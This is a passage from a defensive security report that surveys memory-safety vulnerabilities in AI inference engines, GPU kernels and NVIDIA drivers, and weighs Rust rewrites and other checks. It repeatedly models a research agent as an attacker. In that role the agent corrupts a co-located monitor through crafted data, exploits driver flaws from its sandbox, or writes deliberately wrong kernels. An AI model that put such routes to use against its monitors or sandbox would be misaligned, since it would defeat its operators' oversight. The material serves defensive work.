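Any client could supply the data, because the affected parts of the server include those that handle ordinary inference requests, and authentication is optional for most of the affected parts and off by default. An agent would need a network route to the server. Ordinary Rust and Go don't offer this way of reserving memory, so either language would have prevented the error, though an enormous request might still have used up the server's memory.

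NVIDIA's fix is the best in this group. Version 25.07, released on August 4, 2025, moved the data to a part of memory meant for large or unpredictable amounts, and the server now returns an error if there isn't enough memory. NVIDIA also added regression tests, which should catch the same pattern if a later change reintroduces it. The fix removes these errors, but others of the same type are still possible because the server is written in C++.

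### Ten reports to llama.cpp

Many desktop programs for running models, including Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All, build on llama.cpp. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) describe ten vulnerabilities they found in it for the security company Cyera. They concentrated on three boundaries: the code that connects llama.cpp to Android apps, the web server that comes with the engine, and the reader for GGUF model files. The errors are familiar types, mostly use-after-free, out-of-bounds access and integer overflow. An integer overflow happens when a calculation's result is too large for the space set aside for it, so the program keeps a much smaller number, like an odometer rolling over after 999,999.

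The two most severe vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632, are in the web server. One part of the program can release the model's vocabulary while another part is still using it. Both affect only servers that use an optional feature to unload an idle model. The server requires no login by default, so any client that can connect to an affected server could supply the data.

Accounts of how severe the server flaws are differ. According to the INCIBE page, remote attackers can run arbitrary code. Tokarev and Itach demonstrated somewhat less on the server. They controlled an address that the program then read from, and they write that a full takeover would have taken further work. They did achieve a full takeover in the older Android code. The server flaws still shouldn't be ignored, but a reviewer should note which claims have been demonstrated and which have been inferred.

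These cases are probably the clearest argument for Rust among the flaws in llama.cpp. The researchers found them by reading the code and checking whether one thread could release each object too early. Rust's compiler does much of that checking on every build, and Go and Python avoid the problem by reclaiming memory automatically.

These reports fared worse than the Triton ones. Tokarev and Itach sent their first report in July 2025, and the maintainers closed it in January 2026 without a fix. The web server errors entered the code in December 2025, while that first report was still open. The researchers reported them around April 2026, and the maintainers also closed that report without a fix. MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE programme, never assigned numbers despite months of follow-up, so the researchers turned to VulnCheck, a security company that can also assign them. On June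 1, 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including both web server flaws. The researchers then published their own patches. This is their account, and the maintainers might tell it differently, but anyone can check the state of the code in June.

An operator therefore can't assume that the latest version contains a fix. The researchers advise against using the idle-unloading feature on any server that accepts requests from strangers until the operator has confirmed that the build is fixed. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, adds that organisations should first find every application that includes llama.cpp indirectly, which is the same inventory problem as with FFmpeg.

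CVE-2026-43630, one of the less severe flaws, deserves more attention from people working on AI control than its score of 6.3 suggests. It is an out-of-bounds read that occurs when the server restores a saved session from disk. According to its entry in OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities (*CVE-2026-43630*, 2026), the attacker needs write access to the directory where the server keeps those files. An ordinary attacker would already have to be well inside the system to have that access, but an agent that manages inference servers as part of its research might have it from the start. A related flaw in restoring saved results, CVE-2026-43629, was still unpatched in June.

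OSV last modified that entry on October 28, 2026, nearly three months after publication. Entries change as people learn more about which versions are affected, so reviewers should record the date they checked each one.

### Repeated repairs in the same code

The llama.cpp loader for GGUF, a format designed to hold only data and not code to be run, shows what happens when developers repair one error at a time. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes an integer overflow that made the loader reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. Whoever made the model file controls what the loader writes there. An earlier fix, for CVE-2025-53630, had corrected a similar error in the same source file but missed some places, which build b8146 then fixed. In Rust the arithmetic could also have overflowed, since optimised programs don't check for integer overflow by default, but the program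 would have stopped before writing outside the reserved memory.

The other part is the RPC server, an optional component that spreads a model's work over several machines. It has no login, so any machine that can connect to it can supply data. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes a situation in which the server skipped its bounds checks, which let an attacker read and write the program's memory. Build b8492 fixed this. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp Use After Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* describes the server using memory after releasing it, with much the same consequence, fixed in b8585. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), a less severe entry from August, reports that the fix for CVE-2026-34159 added a single check and left related fields unchecked. The project's issue tracker had automatically closed the report of this flaw because nobody was working on it.

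Another llama.cpp flaw followed on November 26, 2026. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces the official entry, describes an out-of-bounds write in builds from b11450 up to b12658 that could cause a crash or code execution. It gives a score of 9.3, while Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) gives 9.8. Two versions of the scoring system are in use, and scores are comparable only within a version. Neither version always gives the higher score. Cyera's web server flaws score 9.2 under the newer version and 8.1 under the older one.

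The developers had released the fix two days before the entry appeared, and Faisal found no reports of attacks. The flaw was the component's third critical one in about five weeks. The project's documentation had already called the component "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network.

A memory-safe language would have prevented most of these errors, but a straightforward translation into Rust might not. The component lets other machines refer to its memory by address, and a Rust program would need an unsafe block to follow such an address. The developers would have to change the protocol so that clients send numbered handles, which the server can look up and reject if they are invalid. Given how many errors this optional component has had, the simpler option for a reviewer is to remove it, or put it on a network that no agent can reach, rather than wait for the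 next repair.

### Fields that are valid alone but inconsistent together

Keys argues that memory errors in code that reads model files follow a few recurring patterns, and names three: extent disagreement, cardinality mismatch and invalid index domains. A small example helps tell them apart. Developers often compress a model's weights by storing each one with fewer bits. The file then holds the weights in groups, each with a scale factor that converts the stored numbers back to roughly their original values. Suppose a file has 1,000 weights in groups of 100, so there should be 10 groups and 10 scale factors.

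In an extent disagreement, two fields give different sizes for the same thing, such as a header that specifies 1,000 weights and a data section with room for 900. In a cardinality mismatch, two lists that should correspond have different lengths, such as 10 groups and 9 scale factors. In an invalid index domain, a number refers to an item that doesn't exist, such as a weight assigned to group 12 when there are only 10 groups. Each number is valid on its own, so a loader that checks each field only against its own permitted range accepts the file. The native code that later combines the fields then runs past the end of one of the lists.

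The two data-loading flaws described earlier fit this account quite well. The GGUF loader reserved one amount of memory and then wrote a different amount of data. vLLM loaded embeddings without checking whether the parts of each array were consistent with one another.

Keys found such faults in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, TensorFlow Lite, ONNX and model-compression tools. The faults probably recur because different people write the loader and the arithmetic code, and each group can reasonably assume that the other has done the checking. So a reviewer should check the relationships between fields rather than individual fields. For every pair that the native code uses together, the reviewer should be able to point to a line of the program that compares them.

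That line can be in Python. A team that can't rewrite its native code can still check all the relationships once, just after loading, and refuse files that fail. This takes little work and would remove a good part of the risk from files that agents write, but it protects only data that goes through the loader. vLLM's embeddings arrived in requests, so a check on model files would not have covered them. Rust in the loader has a similar limit, because its checks don't cover what a GPU kernel later does with a number the loader has read. One of Keys's public cases, in the compression tool GPTQModel, led to an out-of-bounds read on the GPU.

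Keys also separates four levels of evidence, which are useful well beyond model files. At the first level, someone has read the source code and suspects an error. At the second, someone has shown that a file with the inconsistent values gets through the loader. At the third, there is evidence that the native code goes out of bounds, and at the fourth, someone has demonstrated a consequence. Keys also tests files that should cause no fault, to make sure the test itself isn't producing the result. According to the talk's abstract, "The point is not a crash count". The Triton flaws reach the fourth level for a crash but not for a takeover, which is more informative than their score of 9.8.

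### Flaws that memory safety would not have prevented

Engines that run on several machines have to send data structures between them. Turning the received bytes back into objects is called deserialization, and the easiest tool for it in Python is pickle, the format that can make Python run code as it loads. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how unsafe use of pickle spread through the field. Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack deserialized data from network connections that required no login. They then found nearly the same code in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max server.

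The vulnerability spread because developers copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang, for example, begins with a comment that it is adapted from vLLM. Oligo found thousands of network connections of this general type open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers.

All this happened in Python, a memory-safe language. A rewrite in Rust would probably have removed the flaw as a side effect, because Rust programmers normally use formats that contain only data. But switching the Python code to such a format has the same effect with far less work. Meta switched to JSON in 2024 (CVE-2024-50050), and Modular switched to msgpack in June 2025 (CVE-2025-60455). vLLM instead made a newer engine, which doesn't have the flaw, its default (CVE-2025-30165).

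NVIDIA fixed TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) by requiring each message to carry a code that only a holder of a secret key can compute. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, which may be enough for ordinary purposes. But the software still uses pickle, so an attacker who had taken over one worker process, and with it the key, could presumably use the connection to take over the others. This is a reason to prefer replacing pickle with JSON when the attacker may already be inside the system. At the time of Oligo's report, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had none.

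Connections between internal components are still a weak point. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-105192, in LMCache, which stores intermediate results for engines such as vLLM. Attackers can exploit it if an operator gives one of LMCache's servers an address that other machines can reach, and there was no fix when the article appeared. Until there is one, the network configuration is the only defence, so operators have particular reason to check whether agents' sandboxes share a network with the engine.

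Formats that hold only data are safer than pickle, but calling them "safe" can mislead. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes two flaws in loading supposedly safe models. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode for files from untrusted sources, but a certain kind of model file could still overwrite other files on the computer. MLeap, a library for moving models between platforms, could write outside the intended folder when unpacking an archive (CVE-2023-5245). Writing to the wrong file doesn't violate memory safety, so the same mistakes are possible in Rust.

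JFrog concludes that people should never load untrusted models, whatever the format. A lab that has agents do AI research can't follow that advice, because it needs to load what the agents produce. But it can choose data-only formats, check that the fields in each file are consistent with each other, and open the files in a sandbox with no access to anything valuable.

According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM evaluated parts of a model's output as Python code, so the model itself could supply the harmful data. The vulnerability arose even though Python is a memory-safe language.

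Memory safety also doesn't prevent a program from running out of resources. Alongside the November flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server, Faisal describes CVE-2026-137057, which let anyone who could reach the web server make it hang and use up its memory. The error was in how llama.cpp handled grammars for the model's output, and build b12604 fixed it. In AI control, a hang is more serious if it stops the monitor than if it stops the agent, so operators should decide in advance what agents may do while their monitor is down.

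### A study of 929 bugs

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest thing to a statistic on how many of an engine's errors are memory errors, but it doesn't establish the number.

The study covered llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. The researchers collected the 2,488 closed reports labelled as bugs by December 1, 2024 from the projects' public issue trackers, and drew a random sample for each engine. Discarding reports that were not real bugs or had too little discussion left 929. Two researchers manually sorted these by symptom and cause, and a third settled disagreements. The work took over 500 hours, and the two agreed almost perfectly when they classified half of the reports independently.

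About 65 percent of the symptoms were crashes, but crashes can have causes other than memory errors, so this is not the share of memory errors. Of the 603 crashes, 240 happened while people were installing an engine or converting a model, before the engine had served any requests, and one of the examples is a missing file during compilation. A Python program also counts as crashing when it stops with an ordinary error message.

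The 28 causes don't include a category for memory errors. The closest is faulty release of resources, with 4 cases, and Liu and colleagues warn that such bugs could corrupt memory. The 53 cases of arrays with mismatched shapes and the 39 concurrency problems may also include some memory errors, but the published categories don't separate those from mismatches that PyTorch catches and reports, which are harmless to security. The sample also excludes reports that were still open, and it probably misses most security flaws because researchers usually report those privately.

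The study does help show how well the number of bugs in a piece of code predicts its exposure. Only 41 of the causes, or 4 percent, were in input and output handling. Most of the rest were faulty algorithms, configuration problems and incompatibility with different hardware. Yet many of the vulnerabilities above are in code that reads requests, images or model output. A team that set its priorities by bug count would spend most of its time on code that an attacker can barely influence.

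### The cases sorted by the three questions

The table below is a sample of what people looked for, found and chose to disclose, so it isn't a sound basis for estimating what share of all flaws are memory errors. Security companies tend to pick popular open-source projects, and contests and conferences influence which ones. llama.cpp takes up several rows partly because it is written in C++ and partly because several people examined it closely in 2026. The leading labs' private engines don't appear, which is no evidence that they are safer. The record also leaves out some known dangers. JFrog points out that a library that runs code from a pickle file needs no CVE, since the format works that way and there is nothing to fix.

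Only one row has the model's own output text as the source of the data. Most researchers have had an outside attacker in mind, so they may have examined output parsers, logging programs and monitors less closely than web servers.

| Flaw | Component and type | Who supplies the data | Would a memory-safe language have prevented it? | Did the fix remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | vLLM and PyTorch, out-of-bounds write | Clients of the engine | Yes, apart from crashes | No, it switched the feature off by default |
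| CVE-2026-56340 | vLLM, missing check on embeddings | Clients, if the feature is on | Yes, apart from crashes | Yes, 0.13.0 has the check |
| CVE-2026-22778 | vLLM, address leak, plus an overflow in a media decoder | Clients, and agents whose pictures return to the model | The overflow yes, the leak no | Fixed in 0.14.1, but the decoder needs its own check |
| CVE-2025-23310, CVE-2025-23311 | Triton Inference Server, unlimited temporary memory | Clients | Yes | Yes, with regression tests |
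| CVE-2026-43631, CVE-2026-43632 | llama.cpp web server, use after release | Clients, if idle unloading is on | Yes | No fix by June 1, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-43630 | llama.cpp, out-of-bounds read when restoring a session | Anyone who can write to the save directory | Yes | Patched by June 1, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-27940 | llama.cpp's GGUF loader, integer overflow and out-of-bounds write | The author of a model file | The write yes, the overflow no | Yes, after an earlier fix had missed some places |
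| CVE-2026-34159, CVE-2026-39909, CVE-2026-137567 | llama.cpp's RPC server, several memory errors | Any machine that can connect | Yes, if the protocol also changed | Each error fixed, but more followed |
| CVE-2026-137057 | llama.cpp web server, hang and memory exhaustion | Clients | No | Fixed in b12604 |
| ShadowMQ | Several engines, unsafe deserialization | Any machine that can connect | No | Yes at Meta and Modular, elsewhere only partly or not at all |
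| CVE-2023-5245 and PyTorch's restricted mode | Model loaders, overwriting of files | The author of a model file | No | JFrog describes no fix |
| CVE-2025-9141 | vLLM, model output evaluated as code | The model | No | Fixed, without published detail in Red Hat's entry |

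## Checking GPU kernels and drivers

When a loader accepts a file with inconsistent fields, the code that acts on them is often a GPU kernel. The GPU layer is the hardest part of the stack to move to a memory-safe language. Kernels calculate nearly every address they use from the shapes of arrays, which are often unknown until the program runs, so a compiler can check little in advance. Developers tune kernels by hand for each generation of processor, and a check inside a loop that runs billions of times can slow the kernel noticeably. Other kernels are generated by a compiler while the service is running. Closed NVIDIA libraries, which nobody outside the company can rewrite, do much of the heaviest arithmetic. All of this code depends on a large driver written mostly in C.

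Another problem with Rust is that a program launching a kernel passes it arrays as raw pointers, so the compiler's guarantees about which code may write to which array no longer apply (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026, *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU*). Rust compilers can already produce code for NVIDIA's processors, but kernels written in Rust still need unsafe blocks for basic performance techniques.

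### How a wrong shape becomes a wrong address

A graphics processor usually stores a table of numbers as one long sequence. Suppose a table has 3 rows and 4 columns, so its 12 numbers occupy cells 0 to 11. To find the number in row r and column c, counting from 0, the kernel computes 4 × r + c. Row 2, column 3 is in cell 11, the last one. If a model file gives the number of rows as 4 but contains data for only 3, the kernel reads the first number of the extra row from cell 12, which belongs to something else.

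If the row length is wrong instead, say 5 rather than 4, some of the errors stay inside the array. For row 1, column 0, the kernel reads cell 5 when it should read cell 4, and a bounds check can't detect the mistake because cell 5 is also inside the array.

A kernel can also have more threads than it needs. Its threads are grouped in blocks of equal size, and in a simple kernel each thread handles one number in an array. With 8 threads to a block, an array of 12 numbers needs 2 blocks, which makes 16 threads, numbered 0 to 15. The kernel has to compare each thread's index with the length of the array so that threads 12 to 15 do nothing. If the programmer forgets this comparison or uses the wrong length, those four threads can write past the end of the array.

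Sometimes the index comes from the data. The compression tool GPTQModel uses the group numbers in a model file to look up scale factors. OSV's *CVE-2026-86288* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read in GPTQModel's decompression kernel, in versions up to 7.2.0. Version 7.3.0 fixed it. Keys traced the error from the contents of a checkpoint to the read on the graphics processor, so whoever writes a checkpoint could supply the bad values. The entry has a severity score of only 2.1. That score may be reasonable for someone who loads models from a publisher they trust, but a lab that loads checkpoints written by its own agents shouldn't rely on it.

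The faulty kernel is written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels that looks like Python and is kept in Python files. In a count of code by language, it would therefore be counted as memory-safe. Some of the 88 percent of vLLM that GitHub labels as Python is probably Triton too, so a reviewer should search for Triton kernels separately.

ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine for running models, lacked the same check in its CPU and CUDA versions. According to onnxruntime's *Validate g_idx values in MatMulNBits to prevent OOB read*, the fix checks that every group number is in range and adds tests. Both cases fit the pattern Keys calls an invalid index domain.

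### What an error on the GPU can do

The most common result of an error may be a wrong answer that nobody notices, but an error can also disclose data, even if the kernel never accesses memory out of bounds. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) describes a flaw in the vLLM kernels that decompress GGUF weights, which stored the size of an array in a variable too small to hold it. If the variable kept only the last two digits, for example, an array of 112 numbers would appear to have 12, and the kernel would leave the other 100 cells untouched. vLLM had reserved the memory for the result without clearing it, so those cells still held whatever was there before, possibly data from another user's request.

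An attacker might also alter data. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, studied what buffer overflows let an attacker do on NVIDIA GPUs. They changed a neural network's weights in memory, which reduced its accuracy, in the worst cases to that of random guessing. They also found that the GPUs lacked basic memory protections that CPUs have, so an attacker could use an overflow to run their own code on the GPU. Earlier studies, which tested designs from before 2017, had concluded that such attacks don't work on GPUs.

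It isn't clear how much of this still holds. Guo and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in October 2023, and NVIDIA acknowledged them. Most of their analysis used an RTX 3080, which is now several generations old. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still describes one of the protections as missing, but it relies on the 2024 study rather than a new test. Operators of newer processors should ask NVIDIA which protections their hardware has.

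An error in a kernel normally affects only the GPU memory of the program that launched the kernel. The driver gives each running GPU program its own page table, which translates the program's addresses into physical memory. This protection is limited because a single inference worker can hold both a model's weights and many users' data. If the same process also ran the model that monitors an agent, an error triggered by the agent's data could corrupt the monitor. It is safer to run the monitor in a separate process, preferably on a separate GPU.

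An attacker needs a second weakness to get beyond the GPU. The host program might use a corrupted result as a size or an index in its own native code, or it might have given the GPU access to part of main memory. The driver could also have a flaw, and an agent that can run its own GPU programs may be able to exploit that flaw without any error in a kernel.

### Searching for errors by running kernels

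Ordinary tests miss many of these errors because the program continues as if nothing had happened. Li and colleagues built GPU-Fuzz to find them by varying the parameters of single operations, such as array sizes and the amount of padding around the arrays. Random values would often break an operation's rules, and the framework would reject them before any kernel ran. Two of the researchers therefore spent about a month turning the documented rules for 13 operations into 45 formulas.

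A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, then produces a valid combination. On its own, the solver tends to return the same boundary values, so GPU-Fuzz picks one parameter at random, forbids its current value and runs the solver again. As the forbidden values accumulate, the search moves into new areas. GPU-Fuzz runs each combination in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle (Baidu's framework) under compute-sanitizer, an NVIDIA tool that checks a kernel's memory accesses while the kernel runs.

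The researchers found 13 new bugs, 7 of them in PyTorch, 2 in TensorFlow and 4 in PaddlePaddle. Seven of the 13 were memory errors. Five of those, all in PyTorch, were silent, meaning the framework reported no error. The stray accesses probably landed in memory the program was allowed to use, as in the example of cells 108 to 111, so the hardware did not stop them. The paper's conclusion describes most of the 13 bugs as silent memory errors, but its list of bugs includes only five. Miscalculated numbers of blocks and faulty boundary checks were common causes.

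In five four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz recorded an average of 26 memory errors per run. NNSmith, an earlier fuzzer that generates whole neural networks, recorded none, although it found nearly 300 other bugs per run, mostly numerical mismatches. The average of 26 probably includes repeats of the same errors.

Thirteen operations are a small part of the hundreds these frameworks offer. The researchers also tested PyTorch 2.3.1, which is far behind the current version. When they published, developers had confirmed 11 of the bugs and fixed one more. The parameters in question usually come from the model's architecture, so someone who only writes prompts has little influence over them. But an agent that does AI research may write model code and configuration files, which lets it choose the parameters freely.

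### Searching for errors by reading the code

Fuzzing can only find an error if a test reaches it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rise From The Ashes*, had language models read PyTorch's source code instead. Their tool, PHOENIX, looks for rules that aren't carried over from one programming language to another. For example, the Python layer may require an array to have one dimension, while the C++ layer beneath it is written as if this had already been checked. A tool has to read both layers to find the error, because the C++ code omits the check and only the Python code contains the rule.

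PHOENIX starts from 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 general types of software weakness. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 summarises the pattern and names a function to look up. The model then records how properties such as shape, number type and memory layout pass from one language to the next in the retrieved code. It reports a bug if a rule about these properties isn't carried over.

It raised 36 alarms, and 31 were real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of them and merged fixes for 20. Seven of the bugs were in PyTorch's CUDA code. Not all of the bugs were memory errors; some were inefficient algorithms or faulty diagnostic information. The Clang Static Analyzer, a conventional tool for C++ that also supports CUDA, raised 218 alarms on PyTorch, all of them false.

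One of the seven came from a missing pair of parentheses. Several processes share a buffer, and a check is supposed to reject channel numbers for which the buffer has no room. The correct number of channels is the buffer's size divided by the result of multiplying 4 bytes by the number of processes. With 64 bytes and 2 processes, that gives 8. Without the parentheses, the code divided 64 by 4 and then multiplied by 2, which gives 32. Rust's compiler would have accepted the same arithmetic, so only a further bounds check when the buffer was accessed would have caught a bad channel number.

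Yang and colleagues also ran two fuzzers that use language models, TitanFuzz and WhiteFox. Together the fuzzers found 20 bugs, only one of which was among the 31 that PHOENIX found. Because the overlap is so small, a team with the resources to use both methods should do so. The small overlap also suggests that many bugs remain that neither method has found.

### Using Rust's ownership rules on the GPU

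cuTile Rust, by Elibol and colleagues at NVIDIA and Hugging Face, is an attempt to exclude such errors in advance. The programmer writes a kernel as if a single thread were processing a tile, a small block of an array, and the compiler divides the work among the hardware's threads. Before the launch, the host program splits each output array into pieces that don't overlap. Each copy of the kernel receives its own pieces to write to and can read all the inputs. In the paper's first example, an output of 1,024 numbers is split into pieces of 128, so eight copies run and each writes to one piece. This is Rust's usual rule of one writer or any number of readers. The host program can't touch the output until the kernel has finished.

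The researchers show what this prevents using a kernel that rearranges an array. In the unsafe version, they left out one of the coordinates that determine where each result goes, so several copies wrote to the same place. The kernel compiled and ran, but about 98 percent of the results were wrong, and around 8 percent changed from one run to the next. In the safe version, the programmer can't make this mistake because each copy writes to its own piece of the output without needing coordinates for the destination. The paper also proves that kernels in safe cuTile Rust have no conflicting writes of this kind. The proof assumes that several other components work correctly, including the compiler that translates the kernel when it first runs and NVIDIA's software beneath it.

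Ownership doesn't stop a kernel from reading past the end of an input, so cuTile Rust also needs bounds checks. If the checks stay next to each access, they add 17 percent to the running time of a matrix multiplication and 22 percent to an attention kernel's. The compiler therefore removes the checks it can prove unnecessary and moves others to where they slow the program least. For instance, the host can compare the dimensions of two matrices once, before the kernel starts. With these changes, the checks add no measurable time to the multiplication and 2 percent to attention.

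The comparison on the host is the check that Keys found missing in model loaders. A list of group numbers like GPTQModel's would be harder to check, because the kernel loads the numbers from GPU memory and the check has to stay inside the kernel. This would slow the kernel somewhat, but a bad group number would then cause an error instead of an out-of-bounds read.

The team tested a complete system, Grout, which is an inference engine built on cuTile Rust that runs the Qwen3 models. The table gives median results for one request at a time. The generation speeds are the highest each engine reached, and the last column is the time taken to process an 8,192-token prompt.

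| Model and processor | Engine | Tokens generated per second | Prompt processing, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on an RTX 5090 | Grout | 170.9 | 318.5 |
| | vLLM | 164.3 | 404.6 |
| | SGLang | 166.2 | 432.8 |
| Qwen3-32B on a B200 | Grout | 81.6 | 513.8 |
| | vLLM | 78.8 | 491.6 |
| | SGLang | 77.7 | 507.1 |

Grout is about as fast as the other two with a single request, but the researchers didn't test it with many requests at once, which is how a production server runs. With a single request, generation speed depends mostly on how quickly the processor can read the weights from memory, so any well-made engine should get a similar result. Comparing safe and unsafe versions of the same kernels is a better way to measure how much safety slows the code. When the team converted twelve unsafe kernels in Grout to safe ones, the speed changed by 1 percent or less. All these timings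 were taken before some safety fixes to the part of cuTile Rust that runs on the host.

Of Grout's 25 kernels, 22 are entirely safe, and the other three contain six unsafe blocks of one line each. But Grout, like vLLM and SGLang, passes its dense matrix multiplications, which are most of the arithmetic in a model of this kind, to cuBLAS, a closed NVIDIA library. So even an engine with almost no unsafe kernels of its own spends much of its time in native code that outsiders can't inspect. cuTile Rust still needs unsafe code when several copies add to a shared total, or when the data determines where a result goes in a way that ownership can't confine.

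Two Rust inference projects, Hugging Face's Candle and mistral.rs, already offer cuTile Rust as an option. Among the alternatives, Descend and Mojo are new languages that bring ownership to GPU programming. Rust-CUDA, rust-gpu and NVIDIA's cuda-oxide compile Rust for the GPU but leave more to unsafe code.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cover and in whether they protect a running service or only help developers find errors beforehand.

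| Method | Coverage | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | Only the accesses that occur during a test, but in closed libraries too | Slows programs too much for production | Established NVIDIA tool |
| Fuzzing | Operations whose rules someone has written down | GPU time and manual work, none in production | Research tool for 13 operations |
| Static analysis with language models | Source code in Python, C++ and CUDA, including code that tests rarely reach | Use of a language model, none in production | Research tool, with 20 fixes in PyTorch |
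| Bounds checks | Every access they guard, in production | From nothing to 22 percent in cuTile Rust's tests | Standard in safe languages, less common in kernels |
| Tile-based languages such as Triton | Less manual handling of threads, but no guarantee that indexes are valid | Little or none | In wide use |
| Safe Rust on the GPU | Conflicting accesses and bounds in safe kernels | Up to 3 percent in most tests | New and optional |

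For most teams, the best first step is still to check model files just after loading, and to check on the host any shapes and indexes that arrive in requests. The next step is to run the engine's tests after each update under compute-sanitizer, which can catch errors in NVIDIA's closed-source libraries. Li and colleagues traced one of their silent errors to cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's library for sparse matrices. Rewriting is probably most worthwhile for kernels that take indexes from files or requests.

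Safe Rust may become more useful as AI systems write more of the kernels. Elibol and colleagues point out that the burden then shifts from writing kernels to trusting them. A lab could reject any agent-written kernel that contains an unsafe block, a rule much easier to enforce than a requirement to review CUDA code carefully. The rule would catch honest mistakes well, but it would be weaker against an agent that tries to cause harm. Such an agent could look for errors in the compiler, or deliberately write a memory-safe kernel that computes the wrong thing.

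### The driver

An agent that trains models in a sandbox often needs a GPU, and the agent's programs send requests to its driver. Part of the driver runs inside the operating system's kernel with full privileges, so a memory error there can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

NVIDIA's drivers have had many such errors recently. In May 2026 the company fixed 14 vulnerabilities in its Windows and Linux drivers, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, was a use-after-free with a severity score of 8.8 that could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. A security notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists several more with a score of 7.8, including a buffer overflow in the Linux driver and an out-of-bounds write, CVE-2026-24193. That write could also lead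 to code execution and higher privileges, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24193* (2026). ADGM's notice on the October 2025 update lists another use-after-free and an out-of-bounds read.

The May update also covered the virtual GPU manager, which lets several virtual machines share one graphics processor. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* describes an out-of-bounds write in the manager and lists a use-after-free. To exploit the write, an attacker must be a "local user", someone who can already run programs on the machine. An agent that runs code in a sandbox on the machine may already meet that condition, so the restriction may be less reassuring than it is in most offices.

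Ordinary Rust would have prevented the use-after-free errors and stopped the out-of-bounds accesses. It would not have prevented some of the other flaws, such as one in the Windows driver that let a value change after it was checked but before it was used.

NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, so outsiders can examine the most privileged part of the driver. The CUDA libraries that programs call are still closed, and so is the firmware that runs on the graphics card.

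The main Rust replacement is Nova, a driver for the Linux kernel. The kernel's documentation, *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers*, says it should eventually replace Nouveau, an older open driver, on cards with a GPU System Processor, which runs NVIDIA's firmware. Nova has two parts: nova-core, which communicates with the hardware and firmware, and nova-drm, which builds on it. When virtual machines share a card, the host needs only nova-core and a manager for the virtual GPUs, and each virtual machine can run the full driver. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* lists running so little software on the host as a main advantage, because a crash there is far more serious than one inside a virtual machine. But the design relies on the firmware to create the virtual GPUs, and rewriting the driver in Rust doesn't fix errors in the firmware.

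Nova is still in development. In August 2026 it gained code for the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and its successors, according to 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026). Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá*, reports that part of Nova's support for virtual GPUs will be in Linux 7.5 and the rest won't arrive before 7.6.

Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes a second project, nvdriver, which replaces NVIDIA's main kernel module and is written mostly in Rust. Its developers used AI to help reverse-engineer the original. CUDA, PyTorch and llama.cpp already run on it without changes. Version 0.2, released on December 1, moved more of the memory management from C to Rust. The driver still needs NVIDIA's closed libraries, and most of the testing has been on the V100, a processor from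 2017.

nvdriver shows that a mostly Rust driver can support existing CUDA programs, but it is experimental and its purpose isn't security. The developers want to remove restrictions that NVIDIA places on its cards, and the driver lets consumer graphics processors exchange data directly. That is convenient for training, but on a machine where an agent has one card and its monitor has another, an operator would want to keep such connections off. For now, a production service has little choice but to use NVIDIA's own driver and install its updates quickly. Operators can still reduce the risk by giving a graphics processor only to the agents that need one.

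## Replacing C and C++ with Rust and checking the result

Many of the native components that handle a model's data are small enough to rewrite in Rust, though few operators could replace NVIDIA's driver. The steps are to choose a component, specify its interface, rewrite it, compare the new version with the old one, deploy it, and retire the old code. With AI, the rewriting itself now takes little effort, so most of the work is in the other steps.

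### Choosing a component and planning the change

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, has a Rule of 2 that no piece of code should process untrusted data, use a memory-unsafe language and run with high privileges all at once. The rule is useful for choosing which components to rewrite first. An image decoder in an inference engine's web server often does all three, because it is written in C, reads images that an agent may have made, and shares a process with other users' requests. It should be rewritten before the matrix multiplication code, which rarely handles unchecked data. Sandboxes are also a high priority by this test, but operators can adopt existing Rust software, such as Firecracker, instead of writing their own.

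In *The Great Refactor*, a 2025 proposal to rewrite open-source libraries with AI, Bradley and Sastry also consider how many programs depend on a library, how few people maintain it, and whether it has enough tests to show that a translation is correct. They suggest starting with parsers, network protocols and system utilities. Their criteria can conflict, because the neglected libraries that most need replacing probably have the fewest tests.

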